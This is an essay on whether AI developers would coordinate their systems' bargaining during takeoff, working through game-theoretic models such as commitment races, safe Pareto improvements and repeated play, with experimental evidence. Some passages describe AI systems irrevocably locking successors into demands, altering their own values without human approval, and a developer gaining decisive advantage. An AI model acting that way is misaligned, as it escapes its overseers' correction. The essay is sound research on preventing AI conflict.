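# Close races, successive deployment and clear leads in AI takeoff: when developers coordinate

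## The coordination problem between AI developers

AI systems that rival developers build separately may fail to strike bargains with each other, even if every system does what its developer wants. Developers could try to prevent this by coordinating in advance on how their systems will bargain. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), Stefan Torges argues that whether they would do so depends on the course of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If two developers are racing closely, or if they keep releasing improved versions of their systems, he leaves open whether they would coordinate. He thinks coordination is close to guaranteed only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer may be able to dominate its rivals with or without an agreement.

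The argument borrows from the study of war and from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

### Why aligned and intelligent systems could still fail

Bargaining failure is an outcome that leaves every party worse off than an agreement they could have reached. Torges compares the risk to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet governments both regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a loose sense both were aligned with human values. They still came to the brink of war, though Torges thinks both would probably have preferred complete surrender to fighting it. Aligning two AI systems, in the usual sense of getting each to do (or try to do) what its developer wants, would leave them in roughly the same position. Alignment would be enough to prevent bargaining failure only if the systems had identical goals and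 both knew it.

Greater intelligence does not obviously fix this. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) showed that, because war is costly, settlements that both sides prefer to fighting exist under very broad conditions. It also identified two reasons why rational states might still fail to reach one: they have private information about their strength and resolve, with reasons to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit credibly to a deal. Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applied this reasoning to AGIs, AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level. AGIs might handle both problems much better than states, for example by letting a counterpart inspect copies of themselves, or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. But Clifton adds miscoordination as a further cause of conflict, which inspection and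 binding promises do not remove. Each side may commit itself to accepting only certain settlements before it knows the other side's commitments, and there may then be no settlement that both will accept.

### Two small games

Very simple games are enough to show miscoordination. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the two games below with these payoffs. In both, each player picks B or S. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

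Pure coordination:

| | Player 2: B | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: S** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bach or Stravinsky:

| | Player 2: B | Player 2: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: B** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: S** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If players don't choose at random, both games have two equilibria, (B, B) and (S, S), because a player who switches alone from either one drops to 0. Both equilibria are also Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less.

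In a pure coordination game, the players do not care which match they reach, so they can coordinate by communicating briefly. In Bach or Stravinsky (also called Battle of the Sexes), the players prefer different matches. Player 1 gets 3 from matching on B and 2 from matching on S, and player 2's payoffs are reversed. Each has a reason to hold out for their preferred match, but if both do, the outcome is (B, S) and neither gets anything. For AI developers, B and S could stand for two rules that a system might follow when it divides something valuable with another system.

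The players can easily resolve this particular game if they can both watch the same coin toss. Each then expects 2.5, and Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial standard of fairness recommends the toss. Asymmetric games are harder. In their example, (B, B) gives the players 4 and 1, while (S, S) gives them 2 each. A rule that maximises the total payoff selects B, for 5 against 4. A rule that maximises the worse-off player's payoff selects S, for 2 against 1. A rule that maximises the product of the two payoffs selects the coin toss, which gives 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 against 4 for either match. All three principles are respectable, but two companies that train their systems on different ones have built in a disagreement that neither wanted.

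Torges argues that a sensible system might refuse a poor offer even if refusal meant war, because a reputation for refusing unfair offers makes it harder to exploit. Training could instil this habit through competition with other systems or through imitation of people who have it. A system that accepted any efficient deal would avoid war, but he doubts that developers would tolerate one so easy to exploit.

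Systems can also clash because they have different prior beliefs, the beliefs they hold before seeing any evidence. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) gives the example of a threat. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the target loses 1 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. The target does not know whether the threatener has committed itself to act or is bluffing. If the target estimates the probability of a real commitment at p, its expected loss from refusing is 10p, so it gives in only when p is above 0.1. Suppose the threatener believes the target's estimate is 0.3, and so commits itself, expecting the target to give in. The target's estimate is actually 0.05, so it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had shared the same estimate, the threatener would have predicted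 the target's response correctly and had reason to commit itself only if that estimate was above 0.1.

One reader of that post objected that all this amounts to systems not knowing enough about their counterparts, and that outcomes should be fairly good if even one of the two knew the other well. Transparency would help with the threat example, but it is not a complete answer. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study an extreme case in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's source code before it acts. In their example, two people use AI assistants to schedule a meeting, and each prefers a different slot. If each person expects the other to submit a program that yields to a firm demand, each submits "always my slot", and the meeting never happens. Although the programs can read each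 other perfectly, the people must choose them without seeing each other's choice, as developers do when they fix a design before seeing their rival's.

### The regress

Torges gives two reasons to doubt that developers can leave the problem to their AI systems, even though the systems will presumably negotiate better than they do. First, the systems' priors and preferences over bargaining rules may already be locked in by the time they meet, meaning that developers can no longer change them without unacceptable losses. Second, choosing a rule is itself a bargain. In the lopsided game above, player 1 gains from the rule that maximises the total and player 2 from the rule that protects the worse-off player, so arguing over which rule to adopt repeats the original dispute with the same payoffs. Any rule for choosing between rules will also favour somebody, a regress Torges calls "incompatibility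 problems all the way down".

The regress means that success is not guaranteed, but not that failure is likely, since people face the same regress and often settle. Torges allows that advanced systems might reason their way to principles both can accept, and claims only that training may not select for this kind of reasoning.

DiGiovanni and colleagues use a formal model to ask whether renegotiation just recreates the problem it was meant to solve. In their model, the players' programs first compute what would happen if both played their defaults. If the defaults clash, each program outputs a fallback set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both players as the clash. This set can depend on the program it faces. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed beforehand picks an outcome from the overlap; otherwise, the programs play their defaults.

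The bargaining problem partly returns at this stage, because a player may announce only outcomes that suit it. But the paper proves that, under its assumptions, a player never expects to lose by adding enough outcomes to its set to assure each side of the lowest payoff that side could get in any efficient outcome. In Bach or Stravinsky, that payoff is 2 for each player. No single cell gives both players 2, but a lottery over the cells can do so on average. Players who would have clashed and received nothing get at least 2 each, out of a possible combined total of 5.

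This answers the regress, but only under certain conditions. The programs must be able to read each other's code and recognise a matching fallback. Each player must be certain that the other will not punish a willingness to renegotiate. Both must also use the same rule for picking from the overlap, although neither side gains from one rule over another here, so agreeing on one is a pure coordination problem. Even then, the players are not guaranteed more than 2 each. Someone must also install the matching fallbacks before the clash, so the developers still face the problem unless their systems can redesign themselves in time.

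### Whether developers are better placed than their systems

Torges thinks developers have an advantage here, mainly because they know less. A developer today can hardly tell which bargaining arrangement would favour it decades or even years from now, but it can tell that a catastrophic conflict would be bad. In the second matrix, suppose neither developer knows which match will give it 3 and which will give it 2. Each match then has an expected payoff of 2.5 for both, so their conflict of interest disappears. The game becomes one of pure coordination, which the developers can usually solve just by talking.

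Economists have tested a similar problem in the laboratory. *Ignorance is bliss* (Agranov and Schotter, 2012) reports an experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) in which pairs tried to meet at one of two Chicago buildings, one far more famous than the other. When each player got 5 for meeting at either building, they met 82% of the time. When one player got 5.1 at the famous building and the other got 5.1 at the less famous one, they met 52% of the time, about as often as if they had chosen by flipping coins.

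Agranov and Schotter then hid the inequality. Their players tried to meet at the Empire State Building or a less famous New York building, and the payoffs depended on a randomly drawn number x. When players knew that x was 2, both buildings paid 9 to each player, and they met at the Empire State Building 81% of the time. When they knew that x was 1 or 3, the payoffs were unequal and the figure fell to 33% and 41%. When they knew only that x was 1, 2 or 3, the payoffs were equal on average, and they met there 69% of the time, rising to 78% in the last five rounds. Hiding x therefore helped a lot, but the benefit vanished in a variant where the expected payoffs stayed slightly unequal (about 8.3 against 8.8).

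*Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) reports a less encouraging result. In the experiment, 118 participants claimed discs on a screen, and a pair earned money only if they claimed different discs. Each participant had one disc nearer to them, which hinted at who should take which. The table gives the expected rate of coordination with that hint, for a small and a large conflict of interest.

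| What the players knew | Small conflict | Large conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs, unequal | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Only their own payoffs | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Nobody's exact payoffs | 0.64 | 0.62 |

The rate was 0.80 when payoffs were equal and there was no conflict. Removing all payoff information recovered only part of the loss. Hiding only the other player's payoffs recovered none of it, because people acted on what they knew about their own payoffs.

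AI developers probably fall somewhere between the last two rows. A company that expects to own most of the computing power, for example, has an obvious reason to favour dividing gains in proportion to resources, even if it knows nothing about its rival's preferences. Ignorance did not help in that condition. The experiments also used students and small sums, and the players could not talk to each other, whereas Torges has in mind developers who can. Once the conflict is known, how much talk helps depends on who can send messages. Agranov and Schotter cite an experiment by Cooper and colleagues (1989) in which coordination in Battle of the Sexes rose from 48% to 95% when only one player could send a message, but only to 55% when both could, which is closer to the situation of two developers negotiating.

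Timing is also a problem. Developers' ignorance should shrink as takeoff approaches and forecasts improve, so an agreement is easiest to reach early, when fewer people see a need for one.

A related reason is that negotiators may not know which deals are possible. Torges quotes Oran Young, a scholar of international agreements, who argued in 1989 that negotiators who know exactly which efficient deals are available start manoeuvring for the one they like best, while those who do not know must explore the options together and are less likely to get stuck. This is plausible, but they may settle for a deal that leaves large gains unclaimed. Torges thinks the effect probably lowers the chance of catastrophe but could also leave a significant fraction of the resources of space unused. He adds that on some ethical views that count total welfare, that loss may be too great to risk.

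He also expects loss aversion to help. People tend to fear a disaster more than they value a proportionate gain, and they respond weakly to scale, so human negotiators should care more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning the larger share. There is less evidence for this than for the effect of ignorance. Making the mismatch worse, for instance by changing 0, 0 to −100, −100, leaves both equilibria in place, and each player still prefers a different one. It only changes how much a player risks by holding out. In the Chicago experiment, players already risked 5 to gain 0.1, and coordination still collapsed. In the disc experiment, a smaller conflict went with somewhat better coordination, 0.58 against 0.52, which is mild support.

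The missile crisis is mixed evidence, since leaders with every ordinary human fear of nuclear war avoided it, but only after coming very close. Fear can also make a developer easier to pressure, because a rival who knows that the developer will accept almost anything to avoid disaster can demand more. Torges concedes that the contrast with AI weakens if AI systems turn out to share these human biases.

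In a footnote, Torges adds that human developers share an evolutionary history and, increasingly, a culture. His own evidence suggests some caution about how much they share. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually ran from 42% to 48% of the sum, while across fifteen small-scale societies they ran from 25% to 57%. Torges uses these figures to show how separate upbringings produce different norms, as separate training might in AI systems, but they equally show that people differ in what they consider a fair split.

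Overall, developers seem to have a modest advantage over their systems, but it depends heavily on neither side knowing what it stands to gain.

### How takeoff determines the game

Torges uses a toy model to ask whether developers would coordinate by default. In it, two developers are aware of the problem and have the technical ability to solve it, either with compatible systems (separate systems designed to avoid damaging conflict) or with a joint system. He assumes that both solutions are equally effective and that the costs of coordinating are negligible. The developers then face the game Bach or Stravinsky, and the shape of takeoff determines the order of play.

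| Takeoff | Form of play | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close race: each developer fixes its design before seeing its rival's | Simultaneous | Open |
| Successive deployment: developers release improved versions and meet the problem again each time | Repeated | Open |
| Clear lead: the follower sees the leader's choice and can still adapt | Sequential | Coordination expected |

A clear lead is the simplest case. If the leader has already chosen B, the follower gets 2 by matching and 0 by choosing S, so it matches. In a close race, neither developer has an earlier choice to react to. If one of them could make a credible commitment, a binding choice that others can verify and have reason to believe, that would turn simultaneous play into sequential play.

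Successive deployment gives developers more chances to match, but it also gives them a reason to be stubborn. Losing one round may be worthwhile if it pushes the rival towards the better match in later rounds. Once developers match, neither gains by deviating, unlike in a safety race, where each can gain speed by spending less on safety and so is tempted to cheat on an agreement to be careful.

Torges acknowledges that a lead long enough to produce coordination may also give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to allow complete world domination. If so, coordination would be most reliable in the situations where it is least important.

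The assumptions mostly make coordination look easier than it would be. Awareness is probably the most demanding. Torges thinks unaware developers could still achieve compatibility, by trial and error or because their systems happen to be similar, but considers this less likely. More developers would mean more parties to satisfy, and real negotiations take time and money. He calls the model a "first stab" at the question.

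He also says in a footnote that if developers are ignorant enough of who would gain, the game is pure coordination, and developers who know about the problem and can easily talk and coordinate will solve it. So the order of play matters to the extent that developers can guess which arrangement favours them. In the Chicago experiment, a known difference of 2% was enough to bring the conflict back.

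## Close races as simultaneous choice

Game theorists call two choices simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one chooses much earlier. Torges defines a close race the same way, so the length of a lead in months does not determine whether a race is close.

Suppose two labs are a year apart and both keep secret how they train their systems to bargain. The leader settles on B in January. When the second lab settles on its own design a year later, it knows the leader has chosen a design but not which one. This counts as a close race because the second lab faces the same problem as if both had chosen at the same time. Now suppose the labs are a week apart, but the leader publishes its design while the follower can still change its own. The follower reads that the leader chose B and matches it, so the choice is not simultaneous, even though most people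 would call this race close. Stealing the design would also let the follower match it.

In practice, publication may reveal less than this example assumes. Torges notes that with current training methods, a system's prior beliefs and bargaining rules may exist only implicitly in what it has learned. A lab could let anyone use its model, and rivals still might not know how it would respond to a threat. The follower also needs time to react, and a week is not enough if retraining takes three months. For both reasons, simultaneous choice is more common than one would infer from release dates alone.

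### The game without communication

In the game from the previous section, player 1 gets 3 for matching on B and 2 for matching on S, player 2 gets the reverse, and both get nothing if they don't match. If nothing singles out one player to give way, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which both behave alike. The only such equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each player chooses at random with particular probabilities.

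Let q be the probability that player 2 picks B. Player 1 then expects 3q from choosing B and 2(1 − q) from choosing S. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, so 3q = 2 − 2q, which gives q = 2/5. Player 2 therefore picks its favourite, S, with probability 3/5. By the same reasoning, player 1 picks B with probability 3/5.

| Outcome | Probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 3/5 × 2/5 = 24% | 3, 2 |
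| Both choose S | 2/5 × 3/5 = 24% | 2, 3 |
| Both hold out for their favourite | 3/5 × 3/5 = 36% | 0, 0 |
| Both give way | 2/5 × 2/5 = 16% | 0, 0 |

The players match 48% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 either would get from its less preferred match. In general, if the two matches give a player x and z, the player's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium is xz/(x + z), which is always less than both x and z (Deloche 2004, *Game theory and history of economic thought*).

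Real developers may not play an equilibrium. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case risks from AI, includes in its *Research* list a 2026 post arguing that the usual assumption of equilibrium play in bargaining is confused, and that constraints on what each side believes are a better starting point. On that approach, the game can look worse. Player 1 does better by holding out whenever it thinks player 2 has more than a 2/5 chance of giving way. If two developers each think the other has a one-half chance of giving way, both will hold out and get nothing.

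Making a mismatch catastrophic barely changes this. If each player's payoff from a mismatch is −100 instead of 0, the match rate in the mixed equilibrium rises only from 48% to 50%. A developer who thinks its rival is equally likely to hold out or give way will still hold out, however bad a mismatch would be, because both options carry the same risk of a mismatch and holding out offers the better match. Experiments give some support to the idea that stakes matter little here. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that when players preferred different matches, multiplying the sums at stake did not change the match rate, which stayed close to the mixed equilibrium's.

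The shared coin toss from the previous section does much better, giving each player 2.5 on average. The loser of the toss has no reason to back out alone, because 2 is better than 0. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that the players can replace the coin by each saying "odd" or "even" at the same moment, with identical words selecting one match and different words selecting the other. If either player picks its word at random, both matches are equally likely whatever the other player says.

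Farrell and Rabin nevertheless doubt that people would settle on a coin toss, and expect each player to argue for its own favourite. A developer that expects to win the argument more than half the time, and would give way the rest of the time, expects a payoff of more than 2.5 from arguing. If both developers are that confident, both will refuse to toss the coin.

### Focal points and talk

Players who cannot communicate may still make the same choice by picking an option that stands out. Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point in 1960. He asked where people should go if they had planned to meet in New York but had forgotten to say where, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station. For AI developers, the focal point might be an equal split or a bargaining rule that a respected body had already published. Isoni and colleagues explain that Schelling thought such games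 could be useful models of real bargaining, including when the parties can talk.

Focal points are fragile when interests conflict, as the Chicago experiment in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* showed. An outside recommendation can help, but mainly if it treats the players alike. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) describes an experiment in which players received a public, non-binding suggestion about how to match. When the suggested match was efficient and equal, they coordinated 98% of the time, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When it was unfair, the rate was 16%. In Bach or Stravinsky, a standards body's recommendation of B would be unfair, so it might do better to recommend the coin toss.

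Rival developers can talk to each other, but talk does not guarantee coordination. Economists call messages cheap talk when they do not directly affect payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Such messages can still help players coordinate. If player 1 announces B and player 2 believes it, player 2 wants to choose B, and player 1 then wants to follow through. But player 2 can announce S just as credibly. The two announcements then cancel out, which Farrell and Rabin compare to two people on a sidewalk who keep stepping the same way.

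In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) worked out how much talk can help players coordinate in this situation. The analysis extends to firms choosing compatibility standards. In the model, both players announce a choice at the same time, for one or more rounds. As soon as their announcements match, they carry them out. If the rounds run out first, they play the mixed equilibrium. Crawford explains that the model is symmetric between the players throughout, so they also randomise over what to announce.

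In the game above, with one round of talk, each player has an expected payoff of 1.2 if the announcements don't match. Let p be the probability that each player announces its own favourite. Announcing the favourite yields 3(1 − p) + 1.2p, and announcing the other match yields 2p + 1.2(1 − p). The two payoffs are equal when p = 9/13, or 69%. The announcements then match 43% of the time, and when they don't, the players still match 48% of the time, for a total of 70%. Repeating the calculation gives the rates below. The last column uses the version in which a mismatch gives a payoff of −100.

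| Rounds of talk | Match rate if a mismatch pays 0 | Match rate if a mismatch pays −100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 50% |
| One | 70% | 75% |
| Two | 78% | 87% |
| Three | 80% | 94% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 99.5% |

In the middle column, more talk soon stops helping, because players hold out for their own favourite more often when they have more chances left. In the first of three rounds, each player announces its own favourite 96% of the time. Even with unlimited talk, each player's expected payoff is only 2, which it could get by telling the other to choose.

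The last column is more encouraging, and is relevant to Torges's hope that fear of disaster will push human negotiators towards agreement. In this model, fear helps players a great deal when they can talk at length, but hardly at all when they cannot talk. This result depends on the players keeping to the first announcements that match, and on neither being able to commit itself in advance.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, tested the effect of talk in the laboratory. Their subjects played a symmetric version of the game, in some conditions after sending messages that stated which action they planned to take. They matched 48% of the time with no messages, 95% when only one player sent a message, and 55% when both sent one simultaneously. Crawford puts the rate at 63% for the fourth condition, in which both players sent three rounds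 of messages, and adds that with one-way messages the players almost always ended up at the sender's favourite outcome.

The 48% matches the rate calculated above only by coincidence, because according to Deloche the mixed equilibrium predicted a lower rate for the payoffs in that experiment. The two-way figure may also understate how much talk can help players coordinate. Ellingsen and Östling note in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that 27% of players in the two-way condition chose to stay silent, and Farrell and Rabin observe that many announced plans that nobody had reason to believe. Still, a newer experiment produced the same ranking. In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) found that players told the truth about their preferences roughly 80% of the time, but earned more when only one of them could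 speak.

Rival developers could escape the two-way condition only if both accepted that one of them was in charge. But they would have months to talk in ordinary language, whereas the experimental subjects had only a few fixed messages. Crawford reports that free-form talk in bargaining experiments tended to focus people on the one or two standards of fairness that their shared information allowed them to apply. Such talk helps less when there are two standards than when there is one.

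Deloche recounts a discouraging historical case from Carlos and Hoffman's study of the letters of two fur-trading firms, the Hudson's Bay Company and the Northwest Company. From 1804 to 1821, the firms tried to reach an agreement that would raise their joint profits, with no antitrust law in the way. Each misled the other about its position. They proposed a merger, then a division of territory, then a merger again, and in between they tried to drive each other out of business. Carlos and Hoffman attribute the trouble to private information as well as the difficulty of settling on one deal, so the case is not a clean example of miscoordination. It still shows that firms can struggle to agree for 17 years even when they understand the gains from cooperating.

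### Commitment races

A developer that cannot get its preferred outcome through talks can try to commit itself in advance. A credible commitment to B would make player 1 the first mover and give it a payoff of 3, and Torges suggests that transparency tools might make such commitments possible. But player 2 would also like to commit first, a problem Daniel Kokotajlo named "commitment races" in 2019. Torges mentions that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might adopt a policy of refusing certain offers as part of such a race.

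Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk's work, gives a simple example. Two AIs want the same resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. To illustrate with made-up dates, suppose verification takes two days. The first AI locks in its demand on Monday. The second has seen nothing by Tuesday, so it locks in the same demand. By Thursday both know they have irrevocably claimed 120% of the resource. They acted a day apart, but the race was close because that gap was shorter than the time verification took.

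A 60:40 split is the 3, 2 game in percentages. Assume that if both AIs commit, they clash and get nothing. If only one commits, the other sees this and accepts 40%. If both wait, they divide the resource equally. Let r be the probability that the other AI commits. Committing yields 60(1 − r) on average, and waiting yields 40r + 50(1 − r), so committing is better only if r is below 20%.

The temptation to commit is much stronger if the AIs have no good way to divide the resource when both wait. If they would then play the mixed equilibrium, from which each expects 24% of the resource (1.2 out of 5), committing is better than waiting whenever r is below 47%. So an agreement to toss a coin would prevent some clashes directly and also make a race to commit less attractive.

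An AI could instead commit to demanding 60% unless it verifies that the other AI has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that this is enough. An AI known to back down when faced with a high demand invites high demands, so each AI may decide to keep its commitment unconditional.

Another possible answer is to make greedy demands unprofitable. An AI that considers an equal split fair could accept a demand for 60% with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other AI would then expect slightly less than 50% (60% × 5/6) from making the demand, so it would do better to ask for half. This should deter an AI that knows about the policy before it commits. It cannot deter an AI that expected a softer opponent and has already committed, and the two then face at least a one in six chance of conflict.

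### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way parties bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. It is meant to make conflict less destructive without settling who should get what, so the parties do not have to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni cites the historical precedent of single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies.

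In one version, the AIs make the same demands as before, but agree that if the demands clash they will simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting. In another, a developer gives its system a surrogate goal: the system cares about some harmless event slightly more than about the real harm a rival might threaten, so a rival who wants concessions does better to threaten the harmless event. The system gives in as often as before, but if the rival carries out the threat, nobody loses anything that mattered before the surrogate goal was added. A third version uses the fallback sets in the 2024 paper on program games by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé.

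The condition that demands stay the same is important. Suppose a real war would leave each AI with 10% of the resource on average, while a simulated war, which destroys nothing, would leave each with 50%. An AI facing a demand for 60% would concede to avoid a real war, because 40% is better than 10%. If refusing can lead only to a simulated war, it does better to refuse. The AI making the demand then gets 50% on average instead of 60%, so it has no reason to join the scheme. Each side therefore needs convincing evidence that the other will bargain as if the war were still real.

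The 2024 paper limits the problem by restricting the fallback to outcomes that give a player no more than it would get by conceding fully. In this example, each side would get 40% after a clash. That wastes 20% of the resource, but neither side gains by provoking a clash.

DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but sees several reasons they might not. An AI may fear that its willingness to take part will make others bargain harder, including those that do not take part. The parties may also insist on different improvements. The 2024 paper gives conditions under which neither obstacle arises, but DiGiovanni now says that one of its algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation. The fix looks straightforward, but DiGiovanni has not yet formally confirmed that it works.

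Developers could also rule out these schemes by accident. In DiGiovanni's example, a developer guards against misalignment by forbidding its AI to change its own values without human approval. If a conflict had already killed the people who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could write an exception in advance to allow this, but would do so only if it had thought about the problem.

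Timing may be the hardest condition to meet in a close race. DiGiovanni reports that surrogate goals arguably work only if a party adopts them before any other bargaining commitments. If an AI acquires a surrogate goal after fixing its demands, its rival may suspect that it set them high because it expected the goal to protect it from the consequences. A developer would therefore have to install the surrogate goal early, while researchers are still working out when such goals are in each side's interest.

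## Successive deployment as repeated play

Developers usually follow each system with an improved version, so if two developers' systems clash in one round of releases, the developers can try again in the next. Repetition is a well-known remedy for the prisoner's dilemma, game theorists' standard example of a failure to cooperate. In a coordination game, repetition works differently and can even delay agreement.

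### Cheating and renegotiating

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a jailer who questions two prisoners separately. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. A safety race can have the same structure. Suppose two developers each get 2 per round if both are careful and 1 if both rush. A developer that rushes alone gets 3 and its careful rival gets 0, so if there is only one round, both rush.

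If the game continues, each developer can threaten to rush forever once the other has rushed. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A developer that rushes alone gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, a loss worth d/(1 − d) today. The threat therefore deters rushing if d is at least 0.5, provided each developer can tell when the other has rushed.

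In Bach or Stravinsky, the players face no such temptation once they have matched. Duncan Snidal argued in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) that coordination problems differ greatly from prisoner's dilemmas, including in how repetition affects them. Torges draws on Snidal to conclude that agreements in coordination games are largely self-enforcing. The players still disagree about which agreement to reach.

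That dispute can reopen after an agreement. Player 2 could return to S in its next version and get nothing for a while, hoping to move player 1 to S for good. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) describes governments doing this in trade, where one threatens a mutually damaging trade war unless the others renegotiate the existing terms. An agreement that is safe from secret cheating can still be open to this kind of pressure.

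Fearon also doubts that many real agreements enforce themselves. He thinks almost all international cooperation involves a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem, with a few exceptions such as air traffic control guidelines. Whether an agreement between AI developers would enforce itself probably depends on its terms. If both train their systems to insist on exactly half of any disputed resource, neither gains by secretly training its system to demand more. But if they agree to train their systems to accept 40% rather than fight, each gains by secretly training its system to demand 60%.

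### How long it pays to hold out

Suppose player 1 can either give way now and get 2 in every round, or hold out, getting nothing for k rounds and 3 in every round after that. Holding out is better if 3 × dᵏ is greater than 2, where d is the discount factor. If d is 0.9, holding out is worth it for three rounds, because 3 × 0.9³ is about 2.19, but not for four, because 3 × 0.9⁴ is about 1.97.

This assumes that the rival eventually gives way, but the rival can make the same calculation. If both plan to hold out for three rounds and then give way, they fail to coordinate in the first three rounds and again in the fourth, when both switch at once.

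In the repeated version of the close race's mixed equilibrium, each player gives way with the same fixed probability every round until they match, and they stay matched from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, each gives way with a probability of 16%, so they have a 27% chance of matching in each round and lose 2.7 rounds on average before matching. The table repeats both calculations for other discount factors.

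| Discount factor | Most lost rounds worth accepting if the rival then gives way | Average lost rounds in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 25 |

More patient players hold out for longer, but repetition still raises their expected payoff per round. At a discount factor of 0.9, each player expects 1.96 per round, compared with 1.2 when they play only once, because they can still coordinate after an early mismatch. This payoff stays below 2 however patient they are, so they would still do better to toss a coin at the start.

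Repetition helps developers only if they can survive the early clashes, and it helps much less if a clash does lasting damage. If the payoff from each mismatch is −100 instead of 0, players with a discount factor of 0.9 give way much more readily, but they still have one mismatch on average.

### Evidence from treaties

Fearon's model gives the same result for states. Two states must choose between two deals, and each bears a cost for every year without one. The deals give state 1 a share of x or y, with x the larger, and state 2 gets the rest. If c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs of having no deal and r is the rate at which the states discount the future, the expected delay in any equilibrium where they do not settle at once is

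(x − y) / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y))).

Halving the discount rate r doubles the average delay. In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The average delay is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. If leaders discounted the future by 1% a year, the average delay would be ten years and the chance of agreement in the first year would be about 10%.

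As Fearon notes, Snidal had already noticed that a longer future could make states "more concerned with the exact distributional consequences" of coordinating, but thought the stability of coordination would usually matter more. Snidal and Fearon disagree mainly about the size of the effect.

History gives Fearon some support. States often leave border disputes unresolved for decades, and they expect any settlement to last. Russia and Japan's dispute over the Kuril Islands has cost both trade and investment. Central banks, by contrast, quickly agree to intervene together in currency markets, where they need the agreement only briefly. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, governments made the key concessions in 1967, just before the American negotiators' legal authority expired. Deadlines that trade negotiators set for themselves had little effect.

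These cases differ in many ways besides how long the agreement would last, and Fearon admits that he has only a rough measure of how much leaders valued the future. He reads the early Cold War arms race, for example, as a contest over who could hold out longer, citing a 1955 memo in which the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up indefinitely. But most American officials may have preferred the arms race to any deal they could get, and for much of the 1950s neither side could easily have verified a deal.

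The model also allows only two deals. Fearon notes that when the parties can offer any compromise and know each other's costs of holding out, bargaining theory usually predicts immediate agreement. When they do not know those costs, long standoffs can return, because each party may hold out to show that its own costs are low. Developers could propose compromises, so the two-deal model probably overstates how long they would hold out. A third developer might also shorten standoffs, because if two of the three can adopt a common design without the third, a developer that holds out risks being excluded. Fearon cites France and Germany, which threatened to form their own free trade area when talks with Britain stalled in the 1980s.

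### Taking turns and learning from weaker systems

Repeating the game lets the players compromise by alternating, matching on B in odd rounds and on S in even ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gives player 1 a total payoff of 25.3 and player 2 a total of 24.7, while always matching on the same choice would give one player 30 and the other 20. The players could still argue over whose preferred choice comes first, but the difference is only about 0.5, and they could toss a coin to decide. Neither player gains by departing from the schedule if the other will keep to it anyway.

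Two AI developers might take turns by having both companies' next versions follow the first company's bargaining rule and the versions after that follow the second's. The developers would need to be able to change the rule with each release, which lock-in would prevent.

Repeated negotiation can also make later agreements easier. Fearon argues that when states keep bargaining within one institution, they create precedents that can serve as focal points. Failure to agree also becomes more embarrassing, because it threatens the institution too. He proposes this as a likely mechanism but does not measure it.

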